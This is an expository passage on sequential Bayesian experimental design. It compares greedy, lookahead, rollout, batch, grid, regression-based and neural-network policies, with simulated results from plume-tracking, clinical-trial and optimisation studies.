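Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger check that expected improvement, the knowledge gradient and both measures of uncertainty about a failure probability meet the requirement. Earlier proofs for expected improvement had excluded very smooth Gaussian processes. Dmitry Yarotsky constructed a function for which expected improvement never finds the maximum, but the theorem implies that such functions have probability zero under the prior.

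Consistency is a weak recommendation, though. As the three point out, a fixed sequence of designs that gradually fills the whole space is also consistent, even though it ignores the outcomes. The theorem also gives no error bound for an engineer with 50 runs. *Towards Regret Guarantees for One-Step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives an upper bound for a one-step rule called ROVR on the expected gap between the true maximum and the value at the reported point. This bound shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

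### Rollout

Rollout looks further ahead without optimising every later choice. The experimenter picks a simple base policy, such as expected improvement, and scores each candidate design by simulating the steps that follow it under that policy. In the coin example with a greedy base policy, inspecting one coin scores 0, because the greedy player would then inspect the other. Starting with the third test scores 0.2, so rollout finds the optimal policy.

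The base policy's own next design is among the candidates, so the best score can't be worse than the score of following the base policy. *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* (2019) proves that rollout outperforms its greedy counterpart if the base policy is *sequentially improving*, roughly meaning that restarting the base policy at the next step never gives a worse expected result than continuing the plan it had already made.

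Each simulated step still requires a search for the base policy's choice. *Differentiating Policies for Non-Myopic Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that early researchers managed to look only two steps ahead in one dimension, and that later calculations of up to five steps took hours even for small synthetic functions.

### Optimising a whole tree at once

Jiang, Karrer and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, keep the later choices optimal but sample only a few outcomes at each step. They draw the random numbers behind these outcomes in advance and hold them fixed, so the value of the tree depends only on the designs at its nodes. They then optimize all the designs together instead of running a separate search inside every average. Each branch has its own later designs, so the plan, unlike a batch, can still respond to the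 outcomes.

The number of variables grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three operating conditions and ten sampled outcomes per step, looking four steps ahead means optimising 3 × (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000) = 3,333 variables, and a fifth step raises this to 33,333. Their experiments look up to four steps ahead and show significant improvements over one-step expected improvement on a range of test functions.

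They also try a version that needs less computation because it follows only one simulated future after each possible first outcome. The most extreme form uses a single future in which every outcome equals its posterior mean. The number of variables then grows only linearly with the number of steps, and they report that this works surprisingly well.

### Using a batch to plan the remaining steps

The experimenter can also plan ahead by finding the best batch of experiments for the remaining budget, which requires no recursion. In BINOCULARS, the experimenter calculates this batch, runs one experiment from it, and calculates a new batch after seeing the outcome. Jiang, Chai and colleagues show that the value of the best batch is a tighter lower bound on the optimal value than the one implied by the greedy policy.

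The BINOCULARS paper illustrates the method with a function on the interval from −1 to 1 whose value is known at both ends. With two evaluations left, expected improvement picks the middle point and then a point in the left half, and misses the maximum in the right half. The best batch of two spreads the points out, and so does BINOCULARS. In the paper's experiments on optimisation and numerical integration, BINOCULARS outperforms greedy rules while running only slightly slower. It also does at least as well as earlier methods that plan ahead, and runs orders of magnitude faster.

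BINOCULARS solves the two-coin example, where the best batch consists of both coins. The two-vial example is harder because feedback is essential, and all the batches are equally good. If the technician happens to pick the register and one vial, they must then choose which to do first. Jiang, Chai and colleagues recommend choosing the point with the highest immediate gain, or giving such points a higher chance of selection. Under the first rule, the technician tests the vial first and loses the advantage of the register.

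A related method avoids this mistake by choosing the batch only after the next outcome. Jiang, Karrer and colleagues adapt it from efficient nonmyopic search, a policy for active search. For each possible next test and each result, the experimenter assumes the rest of the budget will go to a single batch. In active search the best batch is easy to find because it contains the items most likely to be targets.

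For example, suppose item A is a target with probability 0.5, while B, C and D are either all targets, with probability 0.4, or all non-targets. With three tests, the greedy policy starts with A and finds 1.3 targets on average. Efficient nonmyopic search gives A a score of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3. It gives B, the optimal first test, a score of 0.4 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5, because a success would show that C and D are also targets and a failure would still leave a test for A.

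### Measured gains from planning further

*Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an experiment in behavioural economics. The experimenter wants to learn a participant's preferences by repeatedly asking them to compare two baskets of goods and rate the difference between them. Large changes between questions may confuse people, so every change in the baskets uses up part of a fixed budget. The experimenter plans with a tree of sampled outcomes and replans after each answer, a method that engineers call receding-horizon planning. The table shows the average information gained across 100 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

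| Steps planned | Budget 100 | Budget 150 | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 5.26 ± 0.39 | 6.12 ± 0.45 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.03 ± 0.55 | 7.47 ± 0.55 | 19 |
| 4 | 6.36 ± 0.59 | 6.94 ± 0.54 | 29 |

Looking two steps ahead increases the information by a third with the smaller budget and by 22% with the larger one. This is a favourable case for planning, because each question affects how much of the budget the next one uses. In a second task, where a sensor takes 30 measurements and may move only a short distance between them, looking further ahead helps up to three or four steps. Beyond that, the gains level off while the runtime keeps growing exponentially.

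Arbelaiz and colleagues test longer plans on a simulated system that tends to stay in one of two regions. To learn how it behaves in both, the experimenter has to push it across a barrier, which takes several well-chosen inputs in a row. They compare plans of 2, 5, 10 and 15 steps, each a fixed sequence of inputs, over 20 runs of 250 observations each. Longer plans generally leave less uncertainty and move the system across the barrier more readily. But the study doesn't include a one-step rule, so the results can't show how much planning ahead improves on a greedy policy.

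Imani, Dehghannasiri and colleagues (2018) compared the greedy policy with an exact solution in *Sequential Experimental Design for Optimal Structural Intervention in Gene Regulatory Networks*. In their simulated networks, up to seven links between genes are uncertain, and each may activate or suppress its target. Each experiment reveals one link, and after the last experiment the researcher changes the network to make cancerous states less likely. Every link is known to activate, known to suppress or still unknown, so seven uncertain links give only 3⁷ = 2,187 information states, few enough to compute the exact solution. Across 100 random networks with 500 priors for each setting, the exact policy always gives better final results than the greedy one, unless there is only one experiment or enough to reveal every link.

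With 12 genes, six uncertain links and three experiments, the greedy policy took about 35 hours to compute and the exact policy took only 16 seconds longer. Nearly all the time went into calculating the effects of possible changes to the network, a calculation both policies need.

Planning can also reduce the need for an initial batch. An engineer often starts with evenly spread points before using a one-step rule. Bect and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of ten points per operating condition, which would take 30 of the engineer's 50 runs if there are three conditions. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) tests this choice on a grid of 1,331 points, with 50,000 simulated searches for each number of initial points. With two-step expected improvement, the total number of runs needed to find the maximum depends less on the size of the initial batch, though the paper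 calls this evidence preliminary.

When the exact solution can't be computed, researchers can still bound how much a one-step rule loses. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) does this for 32 processes that the experimenter can pause and resume, paying for each further result. The paper examines 840 states in which a rule based on expected improvement would stop. It gets a lower bound on the optimal value by simulating a policy that looks many steps ahead, and an upper bound by supposing that the experimenter already knows a component that all the processes share. When each result costs little, looking further ahead finds value that a two-step calculation with only three processes misses.

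### When planning further gains little or does harm

The greedy policy is exactly optimal in a few problems and close to optimal in many others. Tackney, Woods and Shpitser (2020), in *Nonmyopic and pseudo-nonmyopic approaches to optimal sequential design*, simulate a trial with 100 patients, two treatments and one yes-or-no patient characteristic. They compare a greedy design with designs that take one, two or three future patients into account. Over 20 repetitions, the median difference in final efficiency is between 0.5% and 1.3%, and they conclude that planning has no benefit here. This is probably because precision depends mainly on balancing the treatments within each group of patients, and a greedy design can correct an imbalance with the next patient.

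*Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) studies which measurements to take before making a prediction, such as medical tests before a diagnosis. Greedy choices can be optimal or nearly so if the measurements contribute almost independently to the prediction. Planning matters more on data sets that researchers have built so that one measurement determines the usefulness of another. Published examples can therefore exaggerate the benefits of planning. In an example from *Efficient Rollout Strategies for Bayesian Optimization* (2020), expected improvement and the knowledge gradient each place two evaluations near the same point, while a rule that plans ahead explores and finds the minimum. The paper describes the function in this example as carefully chosen.

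A large budget can also make planning less useful. In another experiment by Guo and colleagues, longer plans give more accurate predictions than the greedy policy when the budget allows about 10 observations, but the greedy policy does equally well when the budget allows about 20. With the larger budget, the spending limit affects only the last few choices.

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the number of steps. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares several rules on the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local optima. The table shows the best value found after 100 iterations, averaged over ten trials, with standard errors. Higher values are better.

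| Rule | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement, one step | −16.56 ± 0.42 | −19.29 ± 0.10 |
| Expected improvement, two steps | −16.87 ± 0.42 | −19.69 ± 0.22 |
| Knowledge gradient, one step | −5.58 ± 0.28 | −5.74 ± 0.31 |

Looking a second step ahead doesn't make expected improvement perform better, but switching to the knowledge gradient makes a very large difference. In ten dimensions, a two-step knowledge gradient does worse than the one-step version. Ten trials on a single function are not much evidence, but they show that planning further ahead doesn't automatically give better results.

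Imani and colleagues find something similar when they plan to reduce entropy instead of the risk of a bad intervention. Exact planning reduces entropy more than greedy choices do, but it doesn't lead to better interventions. Many of the links it resolves make little difference to which intervention is best.

Their exact policy also has a disadvantage if the experiments end early. It minimises the risk after the last planned experiment, and the greedy policy has the lower risk until then.

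Longer plans also rely more on the model. In the experiment with baskets of goods, planning four steps gave less information than planning two, although the confidence intervals overlap. Guo and colleagues suggest that errors in their approximate posterior build up along the tree. Errors in the prior or the likelihood can build up in the same way, since every simulated outcome affects the designs and outcomes after it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues therefore treat the batch size in BINOCULARS as something to test by experiment. Planning for the whole remaining budget would be best if the model were perfect, but a smaller batch may work better when it isn't.

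## Approximating the value function by grids and regression

A lookahead rule stops the recursion after a few steps. An experimenter can instead carry it through all N steps and approximate the value function at each one, using either a table of values on a grid or a formula fitted by regression.

### A grid over the posterior

If the unknown θ has K possible values, the grid might contain every posterior whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1. That grid has 66 points for K = 3, 92,378 for K = 10 and about 20 million for K = 20. *Computationally Feasible Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* uses a finite grid of this kind to calculate upper and lower bounds on the value function and a bound on the loss from using an approximate policy.

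Such bounds are possible because Rₙ is concave in the posterior probabilities, as in the stopping problem with contaminated shipments. Interpolating between correct values at grid points therefore gives a lower bound on Rₙ. The risk of any fixed plan is linear in the posterior and gives an upper bound. If the experimenter uses both constructions at every step back to the first, the true value function lies between them. Most other approximations in use don't guarantee such bounds.

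### Constrained backward induction

A continuous unknown has too many possible posteriors for a grid of this kind. Constrained backward induction instead puts the grid over a short summary of the history and bases decisions only on that summary. Anthony Brockwell and Joseph Kadane published a gridding method like this in 2003, and Peter Müller and four colleagues published another version in 2007. In *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning*, Tec, Duan and Müller (2022) explain the 2007 version with two clinical trials in which the only decisions are when to stop and what to conclude.

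In the first trial, a treatment's success rate has one of two known values, which are equally likely. Each patient costs 1 and a wrong conclusion costs 100. The summary consists of the number of patients so far and the proportion of successes. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a success rate from the prior and simulate a trial of 50 patients without stopping. Repeat this 1,000 times, and record which grid cell each trial is in after every patient.
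2. For each cell, collect the simulated trials that pass through it. Estimate the loss from stopping with a given conclusion by averaging the loss it would cause in those trials, whose true success rates are known.
3. Estimate the loss from continuing by looking up the value of the cell that each of those trials enters next, averaging these values and adding the price of a patient.
4. Store the smallest of these losses and the decision that gives it.

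The calculation starts with the cells for 50 patients and works backward. It avoids the nested averages that make direct simulation slow, because each simulated trial supplies one possible next outcome at every step. The whole table uses only 50,000 simulated patients.

The estimates are noisy, however. After 20 patients there are 21 possible numbers of successes, so a cell contains 48 trials on average. If the two success rates are equally likely given the results in that cell, the estimated loss from stopping has a standard error of about 7, while another patient adds 1 to the loss. Tec and colleagues find that their table of decisions is visibly noisy but close to the exact solution. They could make this comparison because a trial with at most 50 patients has only 1,326 combinations of patients and successes, and ordinary backward induction would solve it immediately.

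### What a short summary loses

The second trial has no such exact solution. It is a simplified version of ASTIN, a study to find the best of several doses of a stroke drug. The response follows a curve with two unknowns, the drug's maximum effect and the dose that achieves half of it. The outcomes have normal noise, but the curve is nonlinear in the second unknown, so no fixed set of totals determines the posterior. Tec and colleagues summarise the history by the posterior mean and standard deviation of the drug's advantage over a placebo at the dose that gives 95% of the maximum effect.

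An insufficient summary can assign the same value to histories that require different decisions. Suppose a shipment is equally likely to be contaminated or clean, and a laboratory runs two tests, A, which is correct 90% of the time, and B, which is correct 60% of the time. If the laboratory records the result of each test, it should always follow A, and its error probability is 0.10. If it records only the number of positive results, it has to guess whenever the tests disagree, which happens 42% of the time. Its error probability is then 0.25, which is higher than if it had run only test A.

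In the dose-finding trial, this first kind of loss does not arise at the final decision, because Tec and colleagues define the reward to depend on the data only through the two summary numbers. The reward is 100 if a follow-up trial confirms the drug's effect, minus 1 for every patient in either trial. But two histories with the same summary can still differ in how the next patient is likely to respond.

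This also means that the recursion may not find the best policy even among those that use only the summary. The simulated trials never stop, so a cell can contain trials that the policy would have ended earlier. Suppose that continuing from a certain cell has an expected loss of 0.1 for half the trials in it and 0.5 for the other half, while stopping has a loss of 0.35 for all of them. The average loss for continuing is 0.3, so the recursion assigns continuing to the cell. But if the policy stops the first half at an earlier step, only the second half reaches this cell, and continuing is a mistake. This can't happen with a sufficient statistic, because all trials in a cell then have the same expected loss for each action.

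Tec and colleagues report that a minor violation of this kind doesn't seem to prevent standard methods from finding good policies, but their evidence is limited. In the dose-finding trial, they compare two approximate methods, which give similar decisions. Both methods use the same summary, so the comparison doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using it.

A longer summary would lose less information, but the number of cells in this grid also grows exponentially with the length of the summary, and each cell needs enough simulated trials for a reliable average.

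Müller, Duan and Garcia Tec (2022), in *Simulation-based sequential design*, reduce computation further by using the same decision table at every step. Time then affects decisions only indirectly, for example because the posterior standard deviation tends to shrink as data accumulate. Using one table is reasonable when the trial has no fixed end. With a fixed budget, its decisions can't depend on how many observations remain unless the summary includes that number.

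We can simplify further by describing the decisions with boundaries that depend on a few adjustable numbers. For the dose-finding trial, Tec and colleagues use two straight lines that meet at a point, and three numbers specify the pair. They estimate the average reward for 1,000 combinations of these numbers, fit a quadratic surface to the results and choose the combination at its highest point. The same simulated trials can be reused for every boundary, since a boundary only determines where to cut a trial short.

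The simulated histories can be reused only because the one decision being optimised is when to stop. In the dose-finding trial, a fixed rule sets each dose to the current best estimate of the target dose or the highest dose that the limit on increases allows, whichever is lower. If the experimenter also wants to optimise the doses, the simulated histories depend on the policy, which is not yet known when the simulation starts.

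### Regression from the last stage to the first

Huan and Marzouk deal with this difficulty by alternating between simulating experiments and improving the policy. They also replace the table with a formula. Let Wₙ be the largest expected reward still attainable after n experiments, which corresponds to Rₙ with the sign reversed. Their approximation is a weighted sum

Ŵₙ = r₁φ₁ + r₂φ₂ + … + rₘφₘ,

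where the features φ are simple functions of the state and the weights r are fitted separately for each n.

For one unknown with posterior mean μ and variance v, they use 1, μ, ln v, μ², (ln v)² and μ ln v. If the position of a vehicle also matters, adding the position, its square and its products with μ and ln v gives ten features. The choice comes from the formula for the information gained when a normal prior with mean μ₀ and variance v₀ becomes a normal posterior:

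½ [ ln(v₀/v) + (v + (μ − μ₀)²)/v₀ − 1 ].

This contains μ, μ² and ln v directly, and a quadratic in ln v can approximate the term in v over a moderate range. Huan and Marzouk call the choice a reasonable heuristic and acknowledge that finding good features often takes trial and error.

The method has five steps:

1. Simulate many sequences of N experiments with random designs, and record the state after each experiment.
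2. For every recorded state with one experiment left, search for the best last design and calculate its expected final reward.
3. Fit the weights of Ŵ at stage N − 1 to these rewards by least squares.
4. Move back one stage. For every recorded state there, search for the design with the highest expected value of Ŵ at the next stage, allowing for the cost of the experiment, and fit new weights to the results. Continue back to Ŵ₁.
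5. Simulate new sequences using the policy that these functions imply, mix the resulting states with some from random designs, and repeat steps 2 to 4.

During the real experiment, the experimenter chooses the design that maximizes the expected value of Ŵₙ₊₁ minus the design's cost. This calculation covers only one step, but Ŵₙ₊₁ includes the expected benefit of all later experiments, so the choice isn't greedy. Jones and colleagues describe the method as considering only the next two experiments. That description seems to confuse the form of the rule with what the fitted function represents.

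The fifth step is needed because a formula with six or ten weights can't be accurate everywhere. It should be most accurate in the states that the optimal policy visits, but these are unknown until the policy is known. Random designs, which Huan and Marzouk call exploration, cover states that might be useful. Runs of the current policy, which they call exploitation, concentrate on states that the optimal policy probably visits too. They also include states that the search for a design passes through, since an inaccurate value there can lead the search to the wrong design.

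In most of their plume experiments they fit each function to 500 states, with up to 50 search steps per state and 100 simulated outcomes per step, which takes up to about 2.5 million posterior updates per function. There are N − 1 functions to fit, so the work for a given number of repetitions grows linearly with the number of experiments instead of exponentially.

Unlike constrained backward induction, this method keeps the whole posterior, as a density on a grid of 100 points, and uses it to predict the next outcome. It reduces the posterior to its mean and variance only when evaluating the state after that outcome. A posterior with two narrow peaks can have the same mean and variance as one with a single broad peak, in which case the approximation assigns both the same value. Yet one well-placed measurement might settle which of the two peaks is right, while leaving much more uncertainty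 in the broad posterior.

### Searching for the source of a plume

After checking the method on the linear problem with normal noise, Huan and Marzouk apply it to a chemical leak. The source's position on a line is unknown and has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 4. A vehicle starts at 5.5, moves up to 3 units in either direction before each measurement, and records the concentration with normal noise. The concentration follows a bell-shaped curve that spreads slowly and drifts with the wind. The final reward is the information gained about the source. Each measurement carries a penalty of 0.1 plus 0.1 times the square of the distance moved.

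In the first two cases, the vehicle makes only two measurements. The air is calm until the first measurement, and then a known wind carries the plume 10 units to the right before the second. So the vehicle starts to the right of where the plume probably is and ends up to the left of it.

The first case compares the method with a greedy policy when the noise variance is 4 for both measurements. The greedy policy usually moves left towards the plume, then turns round and follows it to the right. The approximately optimal policy usually starts moving right at once, although this makes the first measurement less informative. Starting early also lowers the total movement cost, which depends on the square of the distance moved at each step. A single move of 1 unit has a cost of 0.1, while two moves of half a unit have a total cost of 0.05. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average reward is 0.15 for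 the approximately optimal policy and 0.07 for the greedy one, each with a standard error of 0.02.

The second case compares the method with a batch design. The vehicle now also has a precise sensor with a noise variance of 0.25, which it must use if the posterior variance is below 3 and cannot use otherwise. The batch design can't account for this rule, because whether the vehicle qualifies depends on the first outcome. Under that design, the vehicle heads right to prepare for the wind. Under the approximately optimal policy, it first moves left, despite a larger penalty, to get a reading that may reduce the variance enough to qualify. The vehicle qualifies in about 55% of runs under this policy, compared with 8% under the batch design. The policy's average reward is 0.51 in the runs that qualify and −0.01 in the others.

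Overall, the approximately optimal policy averages 0.26 and the batch design averages 0.15, again with standard errors of 0.02. The comparison slightly favors the batch design, because Huan and Marzouk let it use the precise sensor whenever the first outcome permits this.

These ratios exaggerate the benefit of planning because every policy loses a fixed 0.2 for its two measurements. Without that deduction, the rewards are 0.35 and 0.27 in the first case and 0.46 and 0.35 in the second, so planning increases the reward by about 30% in both.

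Each case also has only one competitor, under conditions that expose that competitor's weakness. In the first case, a batch design could have prepared for the wind. In the second, a greedy policy would probably also have moved left, and so might often have qualified for the precise sensor. The results show that a policy can gain from both feedback and planning ahead, but they cover only two measurements of a single unknown number.

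The third case has four measurements, a wind half as strong and a variance threshold of 2.5 for the precise sensor. Huan and Marzouk deliberately start with poor random designs, which nearly always move the vehicle about 2.5 units to the left. The first fitted policy has an average reward of −1.20. After one update with states from that policy, the reward rises to 0.65, and it changes little over the next eight updates, staying between 0.68 and 0.72. With more sensible random designs, the first policy averages 0.67, so one update is enough to recover from the poor start.

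There is no greedy or batch result for the third case, so it doesn't show how much planning gains over four measurements. A stable reward means only that more updates with the same ten features no longer improve the policy, not that the policy is optimal.

Representing the posterior on a grid is practical only for one or perhaps two unknowns. In *Sequential Optimal Experimental Design via Stochastic Control*, Huan and Marzouk (2017) replace the grid with a transport map, a function that converts draws from a complicated distribution into draws from a simple one. They build a map for the unknowns and the data together, which quickly gives an approximate posterior for any simulated outcome. They use it to track sources in two dimensions, and show the vehicle's path and the changing posterior in individual runs.

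### How errors build up

The regression at each stage uses estimated values from the next stage, so it inherits their errors. Huan and Marzouk warn that these errors can accumulate exponentially as the calculation moves backward through the stages.

Suppose Ŵₙ₊₁ is wrong by at most e in every state. We calculate the rewards for stage n by averaging over outcomes and choosing the best design. Neither step can increase the largest error, so these rewards are also wrong by at most e. If the fit at each stage adds an error of at most ε without magnifying the existing error, the total error grows by at most ε per stage.

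A regression can magnify errors, though. Suppose an experimenter fits a straight line to values at 0 and 1, which are too low by ε and too high by ε. At 2, the line is too high by 3ε. If L is the largest factor by which the fit can magnify errors, the bound becomes

eₙ ≤ ε + L eₙ₊₁,

where eₙ is the largest error at stage n. The table shows the resulting bound on the error of Ŵ₁.

| Experiments | Functions to fit | Bound if L = 1 | Bound if L = 3 |
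|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | ε | ε |
| 4 | 3 | 3ε | 13ε |
| 10 | 9 | 9ε | 9,841ε |

Linear interpolation on a grid has L = 1, because each interpolated value is a weighted average of values at nearby grid points. A grid is therefore safer than a regression in this respect, although it requires storing far more numbers. For a regression, the danger is greatest in states far from those used to fit it, which is another reason to include states that the policy visits in the fit.

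The first two plume cases can't test this effect, because with two experiments there is only one function to fit. With four experiments there are three functions, but no exact solution to compare them with.

These are worst-case bounds, and errors often partly cancel. An error that raises the value of every state equally does not affect which design is chosen. Errors that differ between states are more harmful, because the search favours designs that lead to overvalued states.

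An experimenter can check the finished policy by simulating it and averaging the true final rewards, as Huan and Marzouk do for all the plume results. Errors in the fitted functions may make the policy worse, but they don't distort this estimate of how good it is.

### Tracking the error, and avoiding the value function

Jones and colleagues estimate the error at each stage and carry it back to earlier stages. They approximate the risk by an emulator, which is a regression plus a correlated random term that represents uncertainty about the risk wherever they haven't calculated it. They call the method Bayes linear because it uses only means, variances and covariances instead of full distributions. When they fit the emulator for one stage, they treat the values from the next stage as noisy data and use that stage's emulator to determine the noise. They then rule out designs that are unlikely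 to be optimal and fit new emulators to the rest.

They apply this to their example of an aircraft that measures gas emissions and can make up to three flights, each described by five numbers. Without any flights, the risk is 196. After the first round of fitting, the expected risk with the best first flight they found is estimated at 32.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A second round lowers this estimate to 29.2. The drop is more than two and a half standard deviations, so the first standard deviation may be too small, though part of the drop could come from finding a better flight. The calculations took hours on a laptop. In this example the risk depends on the flight paths and the wind but not on the measured concentrations, so the plan adapts only to the wind.

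For some problems, the policy may be easier to approximate than the value function. Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications to the Design of Phase I Cancer Trials*, look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The chance of a severe reaction follows a logistic curve, so the posterior cannot be summarized exactly by a few numbers, and they see no simple choice of features for it. They start from a greedy rule that gives each patient the best dose according to current estimates, with a heavier penalty for overdoses. They improve this rule by rollout, then use regression to find a simple formula that approximates the improved rule. The formula sets each dose about a tenth of the way from the greedy dose to the one that would be most informative about the slope of the curve.

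In simulated trials with 24 patients, the total risk, which combines the loss to the patients with the error of the final estimate, is 1.13 for the greedy rule, 0.81 for rollout and 0.92 for the formula. Simulating one trial takes 49 minutes with rollout and 0.4 seconds with the formula. Although rollout and the formula lower the total risk, they give more than the tolerable dose to 29% and 23% of patients, respectively, compared with 20% under the greedy rule.

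## Learning the whole policy from simulated experiments

Bartroff and Lai's dose formula and Tec and colleagues' stopping boundary are policies with only a few adjustable numbers. An experimenter can extend this approach by writing the whole policy as a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable parameters that takes the history and returns the next design. The experimenter simulates complete experiments from the prior, scores the outcome of each one, and adjusts the parameters to raise the average score. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) started this line of work for experiments that aim to gain as much information as possible.

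### One minimum outside the averages

To test a policy π, the experimenter repeats three steps many times:

1. Draw a true value θ from the prior.
2. Give the network the history so far, take the design it returns, and draw an outcome from the likelihood at θ. Do this N times.
3. Calculate the final loss.

The average loss estimates the policy's expected terminal risk. The experimenter then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this average, and simulates new experiments with the new policy. The target of this search is

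R₀ = min over π of E[ final loss when π chooses the designs ].

Moving every minimum outside the averages doesn't raise the risk here, because the minimum is over functions of the history, which can still choose a different design after each outcome. Batch design also moves the minimums outside, but it minimizes over fixed designs, so the risk can rise. Learning a policy also avoids the slow convergence of deeply nested simulation, because the experimenter never has to search for the best later design inside an average.

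The hard part is now finding good parameters. A network can represent only some policies, and a search by small steps may not find the best of those. Each simulated experiment may also still require one nested average at the end, because the terminal risk depends on the posterior.

### A network that ignores order

If the outcomes are independent given θ, their order doesn't affect the posterior, so it shouldn't affect the next design either. Foster and colleagues build this into the network. An encoder E turns each design and outcome into a list of numbers, the network adds these lists together, and a second part F turns the total into the next design:

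xₙ₊₁ = F( E(x₁, z₁) + … + E(xₙ, zₙ) ).

The last of 30 designs depends on 29 observations, which can be arranged in about 9 × 10³⁰ orders. The network outputs the same design for every order without having to learn this from examples.

The sum works like the running totals in an exponential family, except that the functions being added are learned during training. One total can count the observations, so the network can work out how many are left. Blau and colleagues point out that each new observation adds only one term, so the policy doesn't need to store earlier observations. In most models, however, a short list of smooth totals can't determine the posterior, as the Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem suggests, so the network bases its designs on an approximate information state.

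### A bound on the information gained

For a history h that the experimenter simulated from θ₀, the information gain is the average of log p(h | θ₀) − log p(h). The second term contains an average over the prior inside a logarithm. Foster and colleagues replace it with an average over θ₀ and L other values drawn from the prior, which gives the score

g = log [ (L + 1) p(h | θ₀) / ( p(h | θ₀) + p(h | θ₁) + … + p(h | θ_L) ) ].

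Suppose someone sees the data and knows that one of these L + 1 equally likely values produced them. If w is the posterior probability of the right value, then g = log(L + 1) + log w. The score can therefore never exceed log(L + 1), and on average it never exceeds the true information gain. Its average shortfall from the true gain shrinks in proportion to 1/L. An experimenter needs at least 54,000 values to demonstrate a gain of 10.9. Leaving θ₀ out of the average gives an upper bound on the true gain instead.

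The next table shows the information gained in three simulated tasks, with lower and upper bounds where they differ noticeably. DAD stands for deep adaptive design. After every outcome, the greedy methods approximate the posterior and search for the best next design.

| Task | Observations | Batch | Greedy | DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating two signal sources in a plane | 30 | 8.84–8.91 | 8.78–9.06 | 10.93–12.38 |
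| Asking people to choose between money now and £100 later | 20 | 2.52 | 4.45–4.54 | 5.02–5.12 |
| Timing observations of an epidemic | 4 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.11 |

In the first task, the trained network chooses all 30 locations in 0.05 seconds, while the greedy method takes two and a half hours. In the second, it chooses all 20 questions in less than a tenth of a second, so the participant never has to wait. In the epidemic task, it outperforms the greedy method by only about one standard error.

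The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from planning ahead, because errors in the greedy methods' approximate posteriors may also have worsened their results. Foster and colleagues remove those errors in a smaller example where they can calculate the greedy designs exactly, with one source on a line, a normal prior centred on 0, and two measurements. The greedy policy first measures at 0, which by symmetry gives no information about whether the source is to the left or the right, so it has to pick a side at random for the second measurement. DAD first measures at about −0.4, then searches to the right, and gains more information in total.

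Neither bound shows how close a policy is to the optimum, because the upper bound applies only to the information that policy yields, and a different policy might yield more.

### Policy gradients and reinforcement learning

Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, train two networks together. One is the policy. The other estimates Qₙ(h, x), the expected final reward if the experimenter uses design x after history h and then follows the current policy. If U is the policy's expected reward and φ its parameters, the direction of steepest improvement is

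∇U = Σₙ E[ ∇φ π(hₙ) · ∇ₓ Qₙ(hₙ, x) ], with x = π(hₙ).

The slope of Q gives the direction to move each design, and the slope of π gives the parameter change that moves it that way. The Q network resembles the value functions that Huan and Marzouk fit by regression, but the experimenter needs it only during training, because the policy network returns each design without a search.

Shen and Huan give the policy network the complete history and the step number, so it doesn't need an order-free summary. They compute a posterior on a grid, but only at the end of each simulated experiment. A grid with 20 points for each of four unknowns has 160,000 points, and they name high-dimensional problems as the method's main limitation.

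They test the method on three versions of a search for a chemical leak in two dimensions. They also train greedy and batch policies with almost the same networks, so the comparison tests planning and feedback better than one with unrelated methods would. The table shows average rewards over 10,000 simulated runs, with standard errors of at most 0.016.

| Version | Batch | Greedy | Learned policy |
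|---|---|---|---|
| Two measurements, leak starts after the first | not tested | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Two measurements, rising wind | 1.264 | 1.178 | 1.344 |
| Four measurements, unknown size and strength | 2.856 | 3.057 | 3.435 |

In the first version, nothing has leaked by the time of the first measurement, so the greedy policy keeps the vehicle where it is and avoids the penalty for moving. The learned policy starts moving the vehicle towards a corner, where the later measurement will be most informative. With four measurements, the learned policy gains 12% more than the greedy policy and 20% more than the batch design.

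Both of these approaches adjust designs in small steps, so the designs must be continuous. DAD also needs a formula for the likelihood and, in its usual form, derivatives of the model. Blau and colleagues instead use standard reinforcement learning, which learns policies by trial and error from rewards. It can choose from a list of designs and needs no derivatives of the model. The policy's reward after each observation is the increase in the information score. If the policy receives the whole score only at the end, it learns less, scoring at least 9.8 in the task with two sources, compared with at least 11.7 when it is rewarded after each observation.

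In that task, the bounds for reinforcement learning are 11.73 and 12.36, and for DAD 10.97 and 12.38. The intervals overlap, so either policy could be better. The difference is clearer in the earlier experiment with baskets of goods, run here without a limit on how much the baskets change. Reinforcement learning gains between 13.97 and 17.79, and DAD between 10.77 and 13.37. Many pairs of baskets produce an answer at one end of the rating scale, which reveals little. DAD's policies stay in a narrow range of designs near the centre. Blau and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum, which their reinforcement learning method can escape because it adds random variation to the designs during training.

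The earlier example with two coins shows how training can get stuck. Suppose a policy inspects coin 1 first with probability p and otherwise uses the test that is correct 80% of the time. After coin 1, it inspects coin 2 with probability q and otherwise wastes its last observation on coin 1 again. Its risk is

0.2(1 − p) + 0.5p(1 − q).

The best policy has p = q = 1 and a risk of zero. But while q is below 0.6, a small increase in p raises the risk. If training starts at p = q = 0.1 and always moves downhill, it lowers p to zero and stops at a risk of 0.2. By then the policy never inspects coin 1, so changing q has no effect on the simulated risk. The same training reaches the optimum if it starts at p = q = 0.5.

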